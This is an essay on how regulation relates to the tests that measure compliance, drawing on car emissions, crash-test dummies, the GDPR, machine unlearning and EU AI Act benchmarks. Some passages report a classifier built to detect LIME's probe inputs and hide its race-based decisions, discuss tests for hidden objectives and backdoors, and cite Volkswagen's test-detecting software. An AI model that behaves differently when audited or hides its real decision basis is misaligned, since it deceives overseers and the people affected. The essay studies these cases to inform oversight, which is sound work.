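Something similar had happened in California a few years earlier. State law required new cars to have exhaust controls within a year after the state certified that practical devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from teams of independent suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models.

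The carmakers may have had reasons to be slow. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that the inventor Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s, and that the US government later accused the carmakers of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market. The carmakers settled the case.

So the premise that regulated companies have the knowledge is partly wrong, but the argument can hold without it. It needs somebody who can do the work and gains from showing that it can be done. Engelhard, which wanted to sell catalysts, was such a firm. The EPA's hearings gave firms like it a place to contradict the carmakers. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* treats the hearings as a way for regulators to produce knowledge for themselves and for the industry.

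It is less clear who would develop AI tests as Engelhard developed the catalytic converter. Carmakers needed converters to sell their cars, but AI developers have less reason to want a test for hidden objectives, which may reveal that their own model has one. Feasibility qualifiers weaken the incentive further, because a provider can say it has done everything feasible as long as no good test exists, and it gives up that defence by building one. Those who gain from a test are more often the developer's rivals, customers, or opponents in court, such as the copyright owners whose lawsuits gave membership inference a new purpose.

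A rule can avoid this problem by requiring the test itself. Chinese providers write banks of test questions because the national standard requires them to, and signatories of the EU's marking code must offer detectors as well as watermarks. A rule that requires only the property, such as China's clause on accuracy, leaves companies free to go without a test.

### The crash dummy

Airbags are a closer precedent, because the test for them was also inadequate. Few Americans wore seat belts, and in 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, decided to require "passive" protection, which works without any action by the passenger. The version of the rule that reached the courts required every new car to have full passive protection by August 15, 1975.

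Compliance depended on measurements from a crash-test dummy. In a head-on collision with a barrier at 30 miles an hour, for example, the dummy's chest acceleration could not exceed 60 times that of gravity, apart from very brief peaks, and the load on its upper legs could not exceed 1,400 pounds.

Chrysler, Ford and others sued, arguing first that NHTSA could only require technology that was already developed. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). It reasoned that Congress had passed the safety act to make carmakers improve their technology, and that a regulator limited to existing devices could not make them do so. The court added that NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

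The carmakers won on the dummy. The act required standards "stated in objective terms", which the court took to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that instruments, not human opinion, must decide the outcome. NHTSA had used a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that left too much open:

- The neck could be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces on the head.
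- The chest could vary enough to produce very different readings.
- The head lacked a precise design, so the instrument inside it could register different forces in the same crash.

A carmaker could therefore pass with one dummy and fail when NHTSA used another, though both met the specification. The engineers' own subcommittee had said the document could serve only as a guide. NHTSA defended the dummy as the best available and promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if differences between dummies had caused the failure. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would have to judge what had caused the difference in results.

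The majority concluded that NHTSA could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the device for testing it at the same time. The court struck out the specification for the test dummy and told NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. Miller thought the limits on injury were objective enough, since anyone could measure them, and that the act let NHTSA make the industry help develop the dummy. Miller wrote that test methods progress "only as they are needed by advancing technology", so waiting for a finished test before setting the standard reversed the proper order. People now make the same argument for AI rules.

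The majority's argument also applies to AI, because a developer that doesn't know how the regulator will measure robustness can't tell whether its work is succeeding. But the ruling rested on the words "objective terms" in one American statute, so it did not establish that every law needs a finished test. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent clause for high-risk systems.

### What happened to the dummy

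The dummy improved quickly. General Motors, which had not joined the lawsuit, had already sent NHTSA suggestions for a tighter specification. In 1972 it gave the government and the dummy makers detailed drawings and calibration tests. In 1973 NHTSA created Part 572 of the federal regulations to hold such specifications, beginning with those for a dummy called Hybrid II, according to *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly.

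The outcome partly supported both sides of the court. A carmaker did much of the work on the dummy while a binding rule was pending, as Miller had thought possible, and the majority's ruling made NHTSA turn the result into a fixed specification. Part 572 describes measuring tools and imposes no obligations "in itself" (NHTSA 2020), so the regulator can approve a better dummy without reconsidering how much protection a car must give.

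A tighter specification did not make the dummy precise. George, O'Connell and Almqvist (1977), in *A Survey Concerning the Quality of Part 572 Hybrid II Dummies*, ran ten series of calibration tests and four series of six nominally identical sled tests. They found that deviations in the main injury measurements fell within a 30 percent band, which is 18 g wide at the chest limit of 60 g.

It also did not make the dummy a good model of a person, a question the court had expressly left open. *The Highway Safety Research Institute Dummy Compared with General Motors Biofidelity Recommendations* (1974) evaluated a rival that was more repeatable than Hybrid II and more like a human body overall. It still advised against using the rival to approve vehicles, which casts doubt on the official dummy too.

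NHTSA now checks candidate dummies for both qualities. Rhule and colleagues describe laboratory, sled and crash tests that show whether a dummy gives the same readings each time, whether dummies from different makers give matching readings, and whether they respond as a human body would. For one instrumented lower leg, responses could differ from the average by up to 10 percent.

The Hybrid II crash-test dummy represented an average man, so tests with it did not measure the risk to very short women, who often have to sit close to the steering wheel, where an inflating airbag can injure them. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a small female dummy 27 years after the first. A regulator that adopts its first workable AI test should probably expect similar omissions.

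### What happened to the airbag

The ruling left the safety standard without a valid crash test for front seat belts. For the time being, carmakers only had to fit these belts with an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people buckled up, but the standard had also required the belts to pass the dummy test that was now invalid. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit decided that the belts had to meet an older standard instead. That standard covered the belt as a component, including the webbing's strength, width and resistance to fading, but not what happened to a person in a crash.

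Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. By 1983 regulators had issued about 60 official notices on the passive rule. They had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded it, according to the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983). One transportation secretary suspended the rule in 1976 because he expected the public to resist, although he considered the technology feasible. His successor brought it back in 1977, when NHTSA estimated that passive protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

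Carmakers also found a cheap way to comply. By 1981 they planned to fit about 99 percent of new cars with automatic seat belts, most of which people could easily detach for good. NHTSA cited this when it dropped the rule that year. The Supreme Court found the explanation inadequate, partly because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags instead. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American cars in 1988.

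By then, a usable dummy had existed for about 15 years. The first delay happened because the test was missing, but most of the later delay was due to politics.

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the car rules on catalysts and airbags. They conclude that political and regulatory differences, rather than complexity or cost, explain why catalysts arrived so much sooner. According to Lee and colleagues, Gerard and Lave's earlier work identified one such difference. NHTSA could postpone its own rule, while the EPA needed an act of Congress for a long delay, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting NHTSA. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation gives too little weight to the technology, which suppliers and carmakers had to develop together.

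Gerard and Lave argue that a deadline pressures companies only if they expect it to hold. The EU postponed its high-risk deadline six days before it was due to take effect. The postponement required legislation, as changing the Clean Air Act's deadlines had, but a provider that had already paid for new tests got little reward for being early.

### The right to an explanation

In computing, too, some laws came before the means to measure compliance. Since May 2018, the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that computers make about them, such as refusing a loan. The preamble mentions an explanation of the individual decision, but the binding articles do not use those words.

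Before the law took effect, scholars already disagreed about what this meant. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted in 2016 that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would create only a more limited right to be told in general how a system works.

The dispute did produce a technical idea. Also in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations with the GDPR in mind. A lender would tell a rejected applicant, for instance, that an income of €45,000 instead of €40,000 would have secured the loan. This gives the applicant useful information without requiring the lender to reveal its model.

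In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice settled part of the question. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula was not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that saying how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

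The law had less influence on explanation research as a whole. LIME, one of the best-known methods, appeared in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. It makes slight changes to parts of an input and observes the output to estimate which parts mattered most to a decision. Soon afterwards, without any privacy law requiring it, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a large programme on explainable AI because soldiers and analysts needed to know when to trust a system.

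The research has also produced many more explanations than ways of checking them. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that based its decisions on race but behaved differently when it detected the artificial inputs that LIME uses. As a result, LIME attributed the decisions to harmless features. A company could hide discrimination the same way, and the person who received the explanation would have no way to tell.

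A counterfactual is easier to verify. An auditor can submit the same application with an income of €45,000 and see whether the lender accepts it. Acceptance would show that the counterfactual is true, but not that it is the most relevant one. The lender could mention income and omit a change of postcode that would also have led to acceptance.

### Machine unlearning

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Deleting a row from a database is simple, but a model trained on that row may still reflect it. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove that influence without retraining the whole model.

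Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, a year before the EU adopted the GDPR, though EU institutions had been debating the law since 2012. Later researchers often cite the right to erasure as a reason for their work. In a well-known 2019 method, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data into parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' answers. If there are 20 equal parts and one person asks for deletion, the developer retrains only one model, which avoids about 95 percent of the work of retraining them all.

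If the developer does this, the deleted data have no influence on the new model, but an outsider cannot confirm from the model alone that the developer did it. As Anvith Thudi and colleagues explained in 2022, training adjusts a model in many small steps, each based on a small batch of data, and a batch without a given record can produce almost the same step as a batch with it. The same final weights could therefore have come from training with or without the record. They concluded that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model.

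For large language models, even one partial retraining costs too much, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the finished model. Tests of these methods have improved. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, trains a model on facts about 200 invented authors and then tries to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can compare the result with a model that was never trained on those facts. None of the basic methods tested in the TOFU paper was effective.

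A model can also pass such a test while still containing much of the material it was meant to lose. Another 2024 study examined models that appeared to retain only 21 percent of the target material on average after unlearning. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely, which companies do routinely to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of it.

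In 2026 Marino and Lane still included unlearning among the tools software might use to repair a model that breaks the rules. In their design, an automated inspector would re-examine the model after each repair. The inspector could prove that erasure had failed by extracting what the model should have forgotten. Proving that it had succeeded would require training records, as proving the lawful origin of data does, even with a better unlearning method.

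The law's part in this is hard to determine, because researchers worked for most of a decade while it was unclear whether the right to erasure covered trained models. The EU's data protection authorities did not say until December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case whether a given model is.

### Benchmarks for the AI Act

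COMPL-AI is the most direct attempt to turn an AI law into tests. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published it in October 2024, two months after the AI Act came into force. They translated the Act's principles into technical requirements for language models, matched these to 27 benchmarks, and tested 12 models. Outsiders can rerun the tests because the software is public.

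The Act clearly prompted this work, since there would otherwise have been nothing to translate. But most of the benchmarks the researchers chose and organised already existed. The researchers also reported that the available tests were weak in areas such as fairness and robustness.

The results were scores from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the best average, 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 0.75 but scored only 0.46 on discriminatory output. Marino and Lane object to a single overall score because no one can tell from it which part of the system to fix. It can also hide a failure, since a company could raise its average by improving on privacy while its model continued to discriminate.

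The European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step, but a good score does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which for high-risk systems comes from harmonised standards. Other researchers, including Buscemi and colleagues in 2025, continued the mapping. The Act's standard for accuracy and robustness was not on the list of drafts in July 2026. After two years as binding law, the Act had produced a good catalogue of existing tests but few new tests for the hardest requirements.

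### Paying for the test

If companies have little reason to build a test they might fail, governments can pay for it. For example, General Motors developed a more lifelike crash-test dummy in 1973 under contract with the regulator, NHTSA, and used it as the basis for Hybrid III. NHTSA allowed Hybrid III in compliance tests from 1986 and later made it compulsory.

The EU has begun to do something similar. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids worth about €9 million for help evaluating the systemic risks of general-purpose models, including loss of control. The money is tied to a legal duty, because Article 55 makes developers assess these risks and the AI Office has to judge their work. But the amount is small for the task. In the summer of 2026, finding a single cryptographic weakness with Anthropic's model cost about $100,000 in usage, and a thorough evaluation may require many such runs.

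Public money can also produce tests without placing any duty on developers. The British government set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, when no British law required companies to submit their models. The institute has since built some of the most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities. This suggests that staff, computing power and access to models may matter more than a legal deadline. But companies can end voluntary access, and Anthropic withheld a model from the institute in September.

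### Did the law cause the research?

A test that appears after a law might have appeared anyway. The most convincing evidence that the law led to the test would be a comparison with similar research that the law did not affect, or a change in research that follows a change in the law's deadline.

Lee and colleagues tried this for cars. They collected 2,108 American patents on emission control and 6,357 on safety, filed between 1968 and 1998. They asked whether companies patented more in the year after the cost of the required equipment rose, allowing for the general level of car patents.

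Higher compliance costs increased patenting in safety technology, though only for airbags and not for seat belts. They made no significant difference for emissions, where the law is famous for having worked. Lee and colleagues think the 1980s, when the emission limits hardly changed, weakened the average effect. They note that patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s, when the rules became stricter, and that it tended to peak a few years before new limits took effect.

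That timing fits the argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because other events in those years could also have raised patenting. The oil crisis of 1973, for example, gave carmakers other reasons to redesign engines. Patents also measure effort more than results. The statistical effect was clearer for safety, yet the airbag took nearly 20 years to become compulsory. And all of these patents were for equipment in cars, so they are not evidence of whether regulation produces tests.

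Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI tests. One could count papers on unlearning before and after the GDPR and compare them with papers on a related subject the law doesn't mention. Counting papers that cite the GDPR would not be enough, since a researcher can cite a law in an introduction to make existing work look useful. Grants and contracts are better evidence, because a funder usually states what the money is for.

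The EU's delay of its high-risk rules offers another way to test this argument. If the deadline was driving research on accuracy and robustness, that research should slow down after July 2026 compared with research on marking AI output, where the duty went ahead. Even this comparison would be flawed, because the two fields already differed before the delay. Legislators moved the date partly because the standards for the high-risk rules were late.

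## The argument that such rules produce paperwork

Critics of rules that demand unverifiable properties expect companies to respond with documents instead of tests. Their argument has four steps:

1. A company that cannot show that its product has the property shows how hard it tried.
2. Regulators and courts accept this, because they cannot check the property either.
3. Other companies copy whatever the authorities accepted, and it becomes the normal standard of compliance.
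4. A real test then brings its builder no advantage, so nobody builds one.

Most of the evidence comes from older areas of US law, especially employment discrimination, where researchers have had decades to study how companies comply.

### Showing effort

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to show they weren't discriminating. Employers responded by writing antidiscrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, argued that many of these structures were symbolic, meaning that they signalled that the employer took the law seriously whether or not managers treated anyone differently. An equal-opportunity office, for example, could send that signal even if it had no say over promotions.

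Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), found the same incentive in environmental, securities and health-care law. In each, US law reduces or removes a company's liability for wrongdoing by its staff if the company has an "effective" compliance programme. But the outward signs of such a programme are "easily mimicked", and a court has trouble telling afterwards whether the programme worked. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, failing to prevent an offence did not in itself make a programme ineffective. This is fair to companies with good programmes, which still miss some offences, but it removes the most obvious evidence against bad programmes.

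Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do want to prevent violations. Even honest companies pay for structures they may not need, because without the usual ones they face harsh treatment when something goes wrong.

### What judges and regulators accept

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, studied how judges treat such structures. They sampled 1,024 federal district and appeals court opinions in discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had relied on any of 45 kinds of structure and whether the judge had asked if it worked. The researchers counted a judge as "deferring" to a structure if the judge treated it as a sign of fairness without examining it, or despite strong evidence that it was inadequate.

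In one case, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

District court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. With other factors held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds (e^−1.10 ≈ 0.33). A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70 percent, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much.

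Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, since the effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They admit that they cannot settle the question from written opinions. Either way, employers who read the opinions will conclude that a policy helps them in court.

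An earlier study of the same opinions, *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), found that judges were especially likely to rely on an employer's structures when they had to evaluate something they could not observe directly, such as the employer's intent. A hidden objective in an AI model is at least as hard to observe.

Regulators have accepted similar evidence in privacy law. Under a 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Google had to obtain regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, examined the redacted public version of the first assessment. The assessor concluded that Google's privacy controls were effective enough, but the only evidence the assessor cited was Google's description of its programme and Google's answers to the assessor's questions.

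The assessment covered the six months to April 2012. According to the FTC, Google was misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about how it tracked them during part of that time. The company paid $22.5 million that year to settle the charge. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, had discovered the tracking by testing what Google's code did in the browser.

Waldman also interviewed people who had worked at technology companies. One former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". A few interviews cannot show how common this is, and Waldman accepts that many companies take their privacy offices seriously.

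### How accepted evidence becomes the standard

Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the way companies end up shaping the law meant to govern them. Personnel specialists and employment lawyers spread a policy from company to company. Lawyers then present it to judges as normal good practice, and most federal judges have led organisations or represented large ones. An employer without the policy begins to look careless, even though no statute requires it.

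Waldman sees this happening in privacy, where compliance staff exchange checklists at conferences and buy templates from the same software vendors. Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* notes that most recent US privacy bills combine individual rights with internal compliance structures, even though the bills come from states with opposing politics. If companies first created those structures in response to vaguer laws, legislators are now writing the companies' response into statutes.

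*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes a related effect inside organisations. Auditing grew from a neutral way of gathering evidence into a form of governance, according to LSE, the London university where Power is a professor. Power argued that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that organisations change their work to make it auditable. A hospital might have its nurses spend more time on forms, which an auditor can read, and less on comforting patients.

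### Which structures changed anything

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the accepted structures achieve little. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's main book, leaves open the question of what conditions might make symbolic structures effective. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, had already gathered strong evidence on seven measures employers use to promote diversity.

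Medium-sized and large private employers in the United States report the race and sex of their workers to the government every year. Kalev and colleagues used the reports that 708 workplaces filed between 1971 and 2002, and asked each workplace when it had adopted each measure. They compared the race and sex of each workplace's managers with and without the measure, adjusting for national trends, lawsuits, the local labour market and many other factors. The table gives the estimated change in each group's share of managers at the average workplace that adopted the measure.

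| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% to 26.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% to 14.2% | No clear change | 2.4% to 2.5% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7% to 2.1% | No clear change |
| Networking programmes | 19.3% to 20.6% | No clear change | 2.0% to 1.8% |
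| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% to 16.8% | No clear change | 2.4% to 2.2% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | 1.7% to 1.6% | No clear change |

Measures that made a person or group responsible for progress worked best. Diversity training, the most popular measure that the government did not require, raised no group's share on average. It worked better for white women in workplaces that had also made someone responsible. Outside pressure also helped, since the shares of all three groups rose after discrimination lawsuits.

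The method rules out lasting differences between workplaces as an explanation, but not changes that coincided with the measure. For example, a new chief executive might have set up a committee and also promoted more women. The government's category of managers is also broad, so many of the gains may have been in the lowest rank of management.

These results contradict the strong claim that compliance structures are purely symbolic. But a judge who saw only an employer's files would have had no reason to prefer a committee's minutes to training certificates. Kalev and colleagues could compare the effects of committees and training because every workplace had to report a countable outcome. Apart from New York City's impact ratios, AI rules require few such figures.

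### Who would pay for a test?

Whether a company builds a test depends partly on what it can gain by passing. Suppose that the test costs *c*, that the product fails it with probability *q*, and that a failure costs the company *L* in repairs, delays or bad publicity. If passing is worth *B* more than simply filing documents, building the test pays only if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *c* + *q* × *L*

With a cost of $1 million, a 20 percent chance of failure and a loss of $10 million, *B* has to exceed $3.75 million. If regulators treat documents as sufficient, the law adds nothing to *B*. Customers, insurers and the fear of lawsuits may still add to it, so the incentive shrinks but may not disappear.

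China's accuracy clause fits the prediction that such rules produce paperwork, because a provider can comply without knowing its model's error rate. Europe's requirement to mark AI-generated content is a counterexample. It led OpenAI to release a text watermark after years of hesitation. Providers could not comply by merely describing their efforts, because anyone can see whether a detector exists.

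### The same worry about AI laws

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four common proposals for regulating AI in the United States. For each, the paper considers whether experts agree on a technical method for complying and whether the government has the staff and skills to enforce it. The paper warns that legislators who ignore these constraints risk passing "regulation as window dressing".

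| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | May require information that nobody can collect | Agencies need experts to identify and verify the relevant facts |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Large numbers, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | Hard to set standards that suit every use | Supervision and enforcement |
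| Auditing | Hard to find uniform, workable criteria | Keeping auditors independent |

Requiring every AI system to explain its predictions would run into all the technical problems that Guha and colleagues identify. Explanation methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method to use, and explanations may make a system less accurate. Guha and colleagues also report that no US agency was well placed to carry out audits. They recommend starting with duties to report harmful incidents and with oversight of private auditors.

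They cited text watermarks as one example of a technology whose reliability experts disputed. Experts still dispute it, but the EU's duty has brought such watermarks into use. Legislators who waited for experts to agree would not yet have imposed that duty.

Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, is more worried that companies can certify their own compliance with standards they helped to write. A provider of a high-risk system for hiring, education or credit assesses its own compliance, attaches the CE mark that signals conformity with EU law, and does not have to publish the assessment. Industry representatives hold most of the seats in the groups that write the harmonised standards, and the civil-society members are observers without a vote.

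A provider can even decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". It may then start selling at once, without waiting for an official to agree. (Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.)

Wachter mainly objects that the Act requires documents about performance without setting a minimum standard. Wachter compares its rules for general-purpose models to telling villagers how much lead is in their well and leaving them to install filters. The comparison is fair where a regulator could set a limit, as with a hiring tool's error rates. It is weaker for hidden objectives, because nobody can measure the chance that a model has one, whereas chemists can measure lead and doctors know roughly how much is harmful.

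Article 43(6) of the Act lets the European Commission make outside assessments compulsory for most of the systems that providers now assess themselves, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. Wachter is therefore mistaken on one important point, the claim that the Act's binding text offers no way to do this later. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record to judge yet.

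No published study seems to compare AI companies' compliance documents with independent measurements of the same models. The existing studies of vendors' FactSheets and of Europe's training-data summaries grade only the documents. To test the connection, one team could grade the vendors' documents on bias for 50 hiring tools while another measured the tools' error rates. The results would show whether tools with better documents had smaller gaps in error rates between groups of applicants.

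In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues compared what 16 AI companies had promised the White House with what the companies had made public about their conduct. The average score was 53 percent. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the company had published no relevant evidence, so a company with excellent security could have received one.

### Choosing whom to punish

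If no company can show that it meets a rule, an official who wants to punish a particular company can always find grounds. Speed limits also leave the police some choice, since many drivers break them, but a driver can avoid a fine by checking the speedometer and staying under the limit.

Chinese law gives regulators this kind of discretion. The Interim Measures ban certain content outright, but a model can pass under the national standard even if up to 10 percent of its test answers contain a listed risk. A provider can therefore pass its assessment and still be punished for what its model generates.

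There is little evidence of how officials use this power. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing more than 960,000 items of content. Many of its targets were things an inspector can see, such as unregistered services, missing labels and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The list also included lax management of training data, which is more open to interpretation. The published totals do not show which providers the regulator left alone, so readers can't tell from them whether it favoured some over others.

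A case outside AI is more suggestive. In 2021 the same regulator began investigating Didi, a ride-hailing company, two days after the company listed its shares in New York. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It named 16 violations, mostly excessive collection of personal data, but withheld others for national security reasons. The timing suggests that the listing played a part, though the named violations may well have been real.

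Officials can also use their discretion to be lenient. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that Chinese regulators apply strict-looking AI rules gently to help the industry. A company that depends on such leniency has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator.

US courts can strike down a law under the Constitution's due process clauses if the law does not make clear what it forbids or invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people loitering in the street to show the police "credible and reliable" identification. Officers had stopped Edward Lawson, a Black man who liked to walk at night, about 15 times in two years. The law did not specify what identification was good enough, so each officer could decide.

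Businesses get less protection from vague laws. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. It reasoned that a business can study a law in advance and ask officials to clarify it, and that vagueness matters less when the penalties are civil. Courts are stricter when a vague law may restrict speech, which gave xAI a reason to combine its vagueness and free speech objections in its Colorado lawsuit.

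The vagueness doctrine does not help a company whose duty is clear but hard to check. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court explained that a law is not vague merely because a fact is difficult to prove. A law is vague because of "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". A ban on models with backdoors could survive this test, because a model either responds to a hidden trigger or doesn't. A ban on "biased" models that did not define bias would be more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

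Companies are further protected when the government must prove a violation, because an agency that cannot find a backdoor cannot prove that one exists. They lose this protection if the law makes them prove that their systems have the required property. Wachter proposes this for bias, with regulators presuming that a system is biased until its provider shows otherwise. Because common definitions of fairness conflict, most providers would fail at least one, and regulators could target a provider by choosing a definition its system fails. The proposal could work only if the law specified the definition in advance.

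### When a process rule is the better choice

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, defended process rules for cases where regulators cannot easily measure the result. They argued that regulators who can measure the result should usually require it and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it. Regulators who cannot easily measure it can prescribe the same equipment for all companies if the companies are much alike. If the companies differ, the best option may be to make each one study its own risks, plan how to reduce them and keep records.

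Food safety is one of the main examples. A factory cannot test every hamburger for bacteria, because the test destroys the hamburger. US rules instead require the factory to identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them, for instance by recording the cooking temperature.

A process rule is most useful when researchers have measured what the required step achieves, as Kalev and colleagues did for diversity committees. A temperature record is good evidence that a hamburger is safe because scientists know how much heat kills the bacteria. Process rules seem to suit AI developers, who also differ widely and face risks that are hard to measure. But a record that a developer filtered its training data is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because nobody knows how much a given filter reduces a given risk.

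A law that requires planning can change conduct even if it does not require a result. In 2007 Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories and found that those in states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals cut their toxic releases by more than the others. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but did not oblige factories to carry it out. The factories reported their own releases, so part of the apparent reduction may have come from changes in reporting.

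Records also help people who investigate later. In the 2025 copyright case over training on books, the court relied on the company's documents and admissions, without any test of the model. A false record can be easier to punish than a missing property, because investigators can compare the record with emails, logs and the memories of former staff. Companies know this and may avoid writing down what could hurt them. A law can limit the problem by listing the records a company must keep, including those of failed tests.

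### Writing a duty that can tighten

A legislature that has to act before a test exists can still provide for one in the law. Here is how three kinds of clause might deal with backdoors.

| Kind of clause | Possible wording | Who could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility qualifier with a review date | Providers search for backdoors as far as technically feasible, and the regulator updates the required methods every two years | The regulator |
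| Duty triggered by a standard | Providers must pass a detection test from one year after a standards body publishes it | The standards body |
| Access for outside testers | Providers let approved researchers search the model for backdoors and publish what they find | The provider, by narrowing the access |

If a law sets no review date, "technically feasible" can keep the meaning it had when the law passed. The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years to account for new technology. The agency has often missed these deadlines, and environmental groups have had to sue to get the reviews done. A review clause therefore works best when outsiders can sue to enforce it.

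Tying a duty to a standard spares companies a requirement that nobody can measure. The Sixth Circuit took a similar approach to the airbag rule when it told the regulator to specify a better crash-test dummy first. But companies on the standards committee gain time if it works slowly. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for high-risk systems dealt with this by setting a final date for the rules to apply, with or without standards.

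Outsiders can be given access before a finished test exists, and their access can help to produce one. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta that had passed the official laboratory test emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that its software detected the official test and reduced emissions only while it was running. The researchers could do the road tests without Volkswagen's permission because anyone can rent a car.

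Nobody can rent the weights of a closed AI model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act partly makes up for this by letting the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. A law could go further and give access to approved researchers who choose their own questions. These researchers would have an incentive that developers lack, because finding flaws and inventing better tests helps their careers. But each additional person with access to the weights creates another way for someone to steal them. Researchers could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises.
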